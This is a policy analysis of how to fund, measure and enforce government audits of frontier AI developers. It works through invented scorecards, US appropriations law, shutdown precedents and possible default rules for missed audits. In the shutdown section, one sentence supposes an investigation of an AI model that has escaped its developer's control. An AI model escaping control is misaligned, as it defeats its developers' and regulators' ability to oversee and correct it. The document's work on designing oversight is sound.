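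The table shows the scorecard filled in for an invented year. The law requires a yearly audit of each of ten developers, and costs per hour are the same as in the earlier example. The agency asked for $22 million, enough for ten full audits, but received $11 million. It did four full audits and reviewed only documents for the other six developers. To meet the depth standard, auditors must test at least 54 of 60 requirements, work on the developer's premises and run their own tests on its most capable model.

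| Measure | Four full audits | Six document reviews | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered by the law | 4 | 6 | 10, none added or removed |
| Audits due, started and completed | 4, 4 and 4 | 6, 6 and 6 | 10, 10 and 10 |
| Audits that met the depth standard | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Hours per audit | 4,800 | 1,200 | 2,640 on average |
| Access | Premises, staff, records and model | Documents the developer sent | Mixed |
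| Requirements tested per audit, out of 60 | 60 | 15 | 33 on average |
| Serious faults found | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Repairs reported by developers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Repairs confirmed by auditors | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Average days from model release to end of audit | 170 | 60 | 104 |
| Money spent | $8.8 million | $1.8 million | $10.6 million |

The agency can announce 100 percent coverage, but only 40 percent of its audits met the depth standard. The averages are also misleading. No audit took close to the average of 2,640 hours. The quick document reviews lower the average delay to 104 days, but each full audit ended about 170 days after the model's release. By then the developer would probably have released another major model.

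With $11 million, the agency could have done five full audits and left the other five developers unaudited. Instead, it gave up one full audit so that it could briefly review six companies. That may well be the better use of the money, provided the agency reports the two kinds of review separately so that Congress can judge the choice.

The full audits found almost seven serious faults each, while the document reviews found one for every two developers. The document reviews may have missed most of the faults, or the agency may have sent its full teams to the worst developers. Repeating one or two of the document reviews as full audits would help show which explanation is right. The gap between 20 reported repairs and nine confirmed ones also needs explaining. The auditors may have had no time to check the rest, or may have found that some repairs did not work.

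An agency could manipulate these measures too, by padding its hours or by splitting one requirement into five easy ones to raise the number tested. Publishing several measures together is therefore safer, as is having someone outside the agency approve the depth standard before the year begins. If the agency could revise the standard in November, it could lower it enough for all ten reviews to pass.

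### Who should check the figures

Someone outside the agency should also check its scorecard. A department's inspector general can compare the figures with the audit files, and GAO can report to Congress on whether the agency's money and staff matched its duty to audit. The FRONTIER Act's yearly GAO report on IVOs could also cover the depth of their assessments.

Such reviews can take a long time. The HHS Office of Inspector General worked on its health-privacy review from April 2021 to June 2024 and published it that November, seven years after OCR's last completed round of audits. The office read 30 of the 207 audit reports, and all 30 were on hospitals and health systems. An AI law could require a smaller check every year, perhaps of three audit files, and set a fixed date for publishing the results.

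Reading files can show that auditors skipped a requirement, but it seldom shows that they overlooked a fault. To find overlooked faults, a second team has to repeat some of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. In the invented year, repeating a tenth of the work in the four full audits would take 1,920 hours and cost about $480,000, slightly more than the $400,000 the agency left unspent. The checkers should choose part of the sample at random, so that auditors can't predict which work will be repeated. They should choose the rest from work where they suspect a problem.

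Checkers also need freedom to ask why an audit went wrong. MSHA staff from outside the district carried out the Upper Big Branch internal review. The Independent Panel read 28 of their 88 interviews with colleagues and found no sign that the review team had hidden anything. But it found leading questions, and it thought the team had focused on which procedures inspectors broke and given too little attention to why. It suggested using trained interviewers, possibly from outside the agency.

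Someone must then check that the agency corrects its own faults, because its claim to have done so is more credible when outsiders have tested a good part of it. Safety+Health's *MSHA shares blame for UBB explosion* reports that the panel recommended an independent monitor for this. *MSHA Is Making Progress to Implement the Upper Big Branch Internal Review* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2013) tested 38 of the internal review's 100 recommendations. MSHA later declared in its *Corrective Action Plan* that it had addressed all 100 by the end of 2013.

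Private audits need similar checks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent, publicly available analysis of the number and quality of audits. Money from AI companies would bring back the conflict of interest that the analysis is supposed to detect, so a levy or public funds would be better.

### How much the public can see

An auditor's criticism may rest on details that the developer has good reason to keep secret, so a developer that controls publication can weaken the criticism by withholding those details.

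Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed editorial independence for outside evaluators in September 2026. The following month, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks in reporting that the two companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval of full reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

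The talks were still changing when Reuters published, and one source thought Anthropic's position had shifted within days. A contract that Reuters saw is firmer evidence. It bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the contract treats test results as confidential, the company can block publication of an audit's central finding.

Evaluators may also hold back without any formal veto, which a count of redactions would not reveal. METR and Redwood Research, the non-profits that investigated the Hugging Face breach, said that apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

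Some proposed protections for trade secrets could reduce the coverage or depth of audits. One proposal under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If ten developers each had an embedded team all year, the country would need ten separate teams from an already small pool of experts. Another proposal would have company employees watch the evaluators at work, which might make staff less willing to speak openly in interviews.

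More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. A law could do so by requiring auditors to send the full report to the audit agency, with access for GAO and the inspector general, and to publish a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues favour a similar division, with full reports going to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. The law could also require a reason for each redaction and let the inspector general reverse redactions that protect the company's reputation rather than its secrets.

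Most of the scorecard contains no trade secrets. Publishing that an audit took 1,200 hours and tested 15 of 60 requirements would not help anyone copy a model. Developers should therefore not be able to block those figures, and neither should the government, which in June 2026 stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Attackers could use descriptions of unrepaired security faults, so the agency could publish the number of faults immediately and the descriptions once auditors had confirmed the repairs. If the repairs were still unconfirmed by a set deadline, the inspector general would decide what to release.

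## Deciding in advance what happens when funding falls short

If an agency misses three of its ten audits and the law doesn't address what happens next, the three unaudited developers can keep releasing models. Lawmakers can set a different rule when they write the audit requirement. They have good reason to, because courts can seldom make an agency perform audits it has no money for.

### Whether a court can order an unfunded audit

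The main obstacle is the Antideficiency Act, a set of provisions that forbid federal officials to commit the government to payments before Congress has appropriated the money or beyond the amount appropriated. The oldest provision dates from 1870, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, agencies would sometimes use up a year's money early and ask for more, leaving Congress to choose between paying and letting the work stop. Officials who violate the Act risk suspension or dismissal, and GAO's *Antideficiency Act* (2009) adds that some face a fine of up to $5,000, two years in prison, or both.

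Auditors could not get around this by working for free. The Act bars agencies from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies that threaten life or property, because the volunteers might later ask Congress for their pay. Making the audits mandatory would not help either. The Congressional Research Service explains that during a funding lapse, a statute that orders an agency to do something does not by itself authorize spending on it.

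A court has more power when the agency has some money left. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *In re Aiken County* (2013). Federal law gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years, or four with an extension, to decide whether nuclear waste could be stored at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The commission stopped its review with $11.1 million unspent, arguing that this was too little to finish and that Congress was unlikely to provide more. The court ordered it to resume in a two-to-one decision, holding that an agency may not ignore a duty because of a guess about future appropriations. The majority also wrote that if Congress provides no money, the executive "obviously cannot move forward".

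Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought the order would achieve nothing. The commission had requested $99.1 million for one year of the work, and 288 disputed points were still unresolved. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC ordered to resume licensing work* quotes his prediction that the commission would spend part of the money "unpacking its boxes, and the remainder packing them up again". He was too pessimistic, since the commission's staff used the money to finish their safety evaluation by early 2015, but the commission never decided on the licence.

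Garland's objection would be weaker against an order to perform audits, because an agency with half the money for ten audits can finish five, while one with half the money for a licensing decision may end up with no decision. Delay would be a more serious problem. The states and residents who sued over Yucca Mountain first asked for an order in 2010 and got it in 2013, by which time a yearly audit would be three years late. Garland also cited a case in which the same court declined to intervene when an agency had missed a legal deadline by eight years.

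The wording of the duty also affects whether a court will enforce it. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), an environmental group had sued the Bureau of Land Management for failing to protect wild land in Utah from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. It gave the example of a law requiring the Federal Communications Commission to issue certain regulations within six months. A court could order the commission to issue the regulations, but could not dictate their content. On this reasoning, a duty to "audit each developer by 30 September" is far easier to enforce than a duty to "maintain an effective audit programme". Even then, a court could not require a thorough audit unless the statute defined one.

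An audit may not count as an action. The Court limited the term to rules, orders, licences, sanctions, forms of relief and their equivalents, and an audit that ends in a private report may be none of these. A drafter could reduce this doubt by requiring the agency to issue each developer a formal finding of compliance or non-compliance by a fixed date.

Courts have almost no control over whether an agency conducts audits that it is allowed but not required to conduct. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court considered the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme that had served 426 disabled children in the Southwest. The service had paid for the programme from a lump-sum appropriation, and no statute mentioned the programme. The Court held unanimously that judges generally cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum. If CAISI were allowed but not required to audit, and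 paid for audits from the same account as model testing, its director could stop the audits without justifying the decision in court.

The Court added that this discretion does not let an agency simply disregard its statutory responsibilities. GAO advises agencies short of money to fund mandatory work before optional work, starting with tasks that have specific deadlines. Lawrence (2024), in *Second-Class Administrative Law*, calls the category of lump-sum decisions exempt from review ill-defined and objects that it shields even arbitrary choices from challenge.

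Someone also has to be entitled to sue, and federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show that the agency's failure harmed them. States with nuclear waste waiting for a permanent site could show this more easily than a citizen worried about an AI model could. A developer that is not audited has no reason to sue unless the law prevents it from releasing models until the audit is done.

Money that Congress appropriates may still not reach the auditors. To spend less than Congress provided, a President is supposed to propose a cancellation and let Congress decide, but Presidents have not always done so. Bagenstos (2026) describes how the first Trump administration strained the assumptions of appropriations law, most notably by withholding security aid for Ukraine. GAO found that withholding the aid was illegal.

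### Comparing two ways to word the duty

The table applies these rulings to two common wordings. No court has ruled on a duty to audit AI developers, so the entries are predictions.

| Money available | "Shall audit each developer annually" | "Shall audit, subject to appropriations" |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agency breaks the law, but a court cannot order the audits | The agency has no duty to perform |
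| Enough for half the audits, in a separate account | A court could order half; the agency is in breach for the rest | A court could order half; the agency is not in breach |
| A lump sum that also pays for other work | Audits should come before optional work | The agency has a stronger argument that Congress left the division to it |
| Enough for every audit | A court could order them all | A court could order them all |

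The two wordings differ most in effect when audits share a budget with other work, as they probably would at CAISI. The unconditional duty is better in that case because it gives audits priority. But neither wording specifies what happens to a developer whose audit does not take place.

### What shutdowns stopped

When funding lapses, federal agencies can continue work they can pay for with unexpired money, such as multi-year appropriations or fees left over from earlier years. They can also respond to emergencies that threaten life or property, but the Antideficiency Act excludes "ongoing, regular functions" from this exception unless stopping them would create an imminent threat.

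In the 35-day shutdown of 2018–2019, inspection coverage depended partly on which spending bills Congress had already passed. The Labor Department was already funded for the year, so mine inspections continued as usual. FDA's appropriation lapsed, and the agency suspended routine food inspections. After about three weeks, it brought inspectors back without pay to inspect high-risk facilities, which may help explain why it missed so few of those inspections that year.

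The 2025 shutdown lasted 42 days and affected more inspectorates, because Congress had passed none of its twelve regular spending bills. States suspended most routine nursing home surveys but continued to investigate complaints that residents were in immediate danger. The pause in nuclear security inspections described earlier also happened during this shutdown.

In both shutdowns, FDA used leftover fees to keep reviewing drug applications it had already received, but it could not accept new ones that required a fee for the current year. Meat inspectors at the Agriculture Department kept working under the safety exception. Slaughterhouses cannot legally operate without them, so sending them home would also have interrupted the country's meat supply.

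A routine audit of an AI developer would probably not qualify for the safety exception, though an investigation of a model that had escaped its developer's control might. In a 42-day shutdown, the 20 auditors in the worked example would lose about 2,800 hours, a little over half the time one audit takes. The agency has no spare hours, so it would finish four audits instead of five. Any auditors it kept at work would have to wait for their pay, and many could easily find jobs in industry.

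### A bill that lets the developer proceed

One pending federal bill, the American AI Security Act, specifies what happens if the government does not finish a review. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

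The NSA would have 30 days for each review. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the agency could extend a review once, by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

That default prevents officials from blocking a model indefinitely by doing nothing. Such delays are a reasonable concern after the administration restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 without explanation, and even sixty days is a long time for a company that may release a new model every few months. But the default also means that the public bears the risk whenever the NSA has too few reviewers.

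Suppose ten developers each release three covered models a year, evenly spaced, and the NSA has two teams that each review one model at a time. At 30 days per review, the teams can complete 24 of the 30 reviews, and the other six models are released without review. If every review needs the extension, which allows a deeper look at each model, the teams can complete only 12, and 18 models are released without review.

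A developer could also gain from answering questions slowly, since the deadline would keep approaching while the NSA waited. To prevent this, the bill could pause the countdown until the developer replies. The NSA might then ask needless questions to get more time, so it should have to list any missing information within a few days of receiving a model.

Congress would have little reason to fix a shortage of reviewers, because missed reviews would not delay any products. Outsiders might not know about the shortage, since the NSA's detailed budget is classified. The bill could at least require the NSA to publish how many models developers deployed after it missed a review deadline. It could also extend the delay before release, but only for models that showed dangerous capabilities in early tests.

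### Other defaults and their incentives

Yearly company audits raise the same choice. If developers can carry on as usual after a missed audit, they have no reason to support the agency's budget and may benefit from a cut. The agency can save money by postponing its hardest audits, and Congress can underfund the programme without hearing complaints.

If a developer had to wait for its overdue audit before releasing another major model, it would lobby for the agency's funding, as drug companies do for the FDA's. It could also sue, because the delay would plainly harm it. Congress would find a shortfall hard to ignore. But this default would also give agency officials the power to hold up a company they disliked by auditing it last, or to rush an audit for one they favoured. A budget deadlock could also stop releases by developers that had done nothing wrong.

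A licensed private auditor could do the audit instead, at the developer's expense. The developer would avoid most of the delay, and coverage would not fall. Congress might then rely on private auditors every year and stop funding public ones, which would leave the agency unable to check the private auditors' work. Because the developer would pay the auditor, the agency should choose the auditor to limit the conflict of interest. The statute should also expressly authorize the substitution, to avoid any argument that the agency is accepting services the Antideficiency Act forbids.

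This default works only if enough auditors are ready before the shortfall. The assessments defined in the FRONTIER Act could serve as substitutes, but only after the Commerce Department had licensed an IVO. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This objection is strong for tests involving weapons but weaker for audits of whether a company followed its own safety framework.

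Congress could also let the auditing agency cut back its required audits in a published order of priority. Courts have long accepted similar rationing of benefits. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Supreme Court said that a hypothetical agency with enough money for only 10,000 of 20,000 eligible people could adopt a rational standard for choosing among them, but would have to make the standard known. When a drought in 1980 left the Small Business Administration unable to meet demand for disaster loans, it capped them at 60 percent of physical losses instead of lending first-come, first-served. GAO found this within the agency's discretion.

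A priority order would direct the remaining audits to the most dangerous developers and make the effects of a budget cut predictable. But the lowest-ranked developers would know that they probably wouldn't be audited that year. Congress would also feel less pressure to restore funding than if developers had to wait for their audits, because the agency could skip audits without breaking the law.

### One shortfall under each default

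Suppose a law requires yearly audits of ten developers at $2.2 million each. The programme costs $22 million a year, but Congress provides $15.4 million, enough for seven audits. As in the earlier example, two developers each account for 30 percent of total risk and the other eight for 5 percent each. Unless the law sets a priority order, the agency audits developers in an order unrelated to risk.

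Suppose that under the waiting rule, the other three developers cannot release a major model for six months, until the next year's money arrives. If each loses $1 million a day, together they lose about $546 million because Congress did not provide $6.6 million. If private auditors do the audits instead, the three developers pay $6.6 million for them, plus $225,000 for the agency to check the reports, at the 300 hours per report assumed earlier.

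| Default after a missed audit | Audits completed | Cost to the three developers | Share of risk audited | Effect on the three developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer proceeds | 7 | None | 70% on average | Release models as usual |
| Developer waits | 7 | About $546 million | 70% on average | No major release for six months |
| Private auditor steps in | 10 | About $6.8 million | 100% | Release models as usual |
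| Duty shrinks by order of risk | 7 | None | 85% | Release models as usual |

The waiting rule leaves the same share of risk unaudited as letting developers proceed, but it keeps new models from those developers off the market. It does not affect models they have already released. The cost estimate depends heavily on the invented figure of $1 million a day. But even at $100,000 a day, the three developers would lose about $55 million, so they would be much better off paying for the audits themselves.

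Combining private auditors with a priority order works better than either alone. The agency would audit the seven riskiest developers itself and assign private auditors to the other three, which account for 15 percent of the risk. All ten would then be audited. If no private auditor were available, a developer could have a short grace period before it had to wait. The agency should name the substitute auditors before the year begins, because it might be unable to do so during a shutdown.

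### Money and warnings arranged in advance

A good default limits the damage from a shortfall, but Congress can also make shortfalls smaller and less frequent by making audit money available for several years, or until it is spent, instead of for one year. The agency could then carry unspent money into the next year and use it to keep working through a lapse in appropriations. Even with one-year money, the agency has five years after the money expires to pay for commitments it made beforehand. If it signs a contract with a private auditor in time, it can generally still pay the bill during a shutdown.

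Keeping a $22 million programme running through a 42-day shutdown would cost about $2.5 million. The agency must hold this modest reserve in an account it can legally use for audits, because the limits on moving money between accounts apply even to temporary loans, according to GAO. During the 2025 shutdown, the administration reportedly used leftover research funds to pay military personnel, arguing that more general funds became available once the specific appropriation for military pay had lapsed. The Congressional Research Service says this reasoning appears to be novel, so an audit agency shouldn't rely on it.

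Congress can authorize transfers between accounts, but the usual limits may be too low to help. The Agriculture Department can normally increase an account by no more than 7 percent through transfers. That limit would add almost $1.1 million to the $15.4 million in the example, half the cost of one audit. A 15 percent limit would allow enough for one more audit.

In rare cases, Congress lets an agency sign contracts before it has appropriated the money. The Defense Department can buy food, fuel and medical supplies this way. The same authority would let an AI agency hire private auditors during a budget deadlock, but Congress would then have to pay for contracts it had not funded. The Antideficiency Act exists to prevent agencies from putting Congress in that position, so any such authority should have a low spending limit.

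Congress also needs to hear about a shortfall while it still has time to respond. Officials now risk much more by overspending than by missing an inspection. An agency that violates the Antideficiency Act must report it immediately to the President and Congress, and GAO's *Antideficiency Act Background* says the report should include a request for more money when needed. Agencies have no comparable general duty to report that they skipped a mandatory inspection. FDA calculated how many foreign food inspections it needed but never sent Congress the result.

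An AI audit law could require the agency to issue a notice within 30 days of each appropriation or continuing resolution, stating how many audits are due, how many it can afford and what the rest would cost. In the example, the agency would report ten audits due, seven funded and a gap of $6.6 million. It should publish the notice and send it to the committees that write the spending bills as well as those that wrote the audit duty. To stop officials from suppressing bad news, the law could require GAO to publish its own estimate if the notice is late.

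If developers pay for the programme, the total charge should rise with the number of developers. If four more companies cross the legal threshold, a fixed budget of $22 million would still pay for only ten audits, and coverage would fall to 71 percent. A formula that adds $2.2 million for each new company would raise the budget to $30.8 million, and the agency could split the charge among developers according to their AI spending. The law should also let the agency spend the extra money without a new appropriation. Hiring would take longer than collecting the money, so the agency might have to assign private auditors to the four new companies in their first year.
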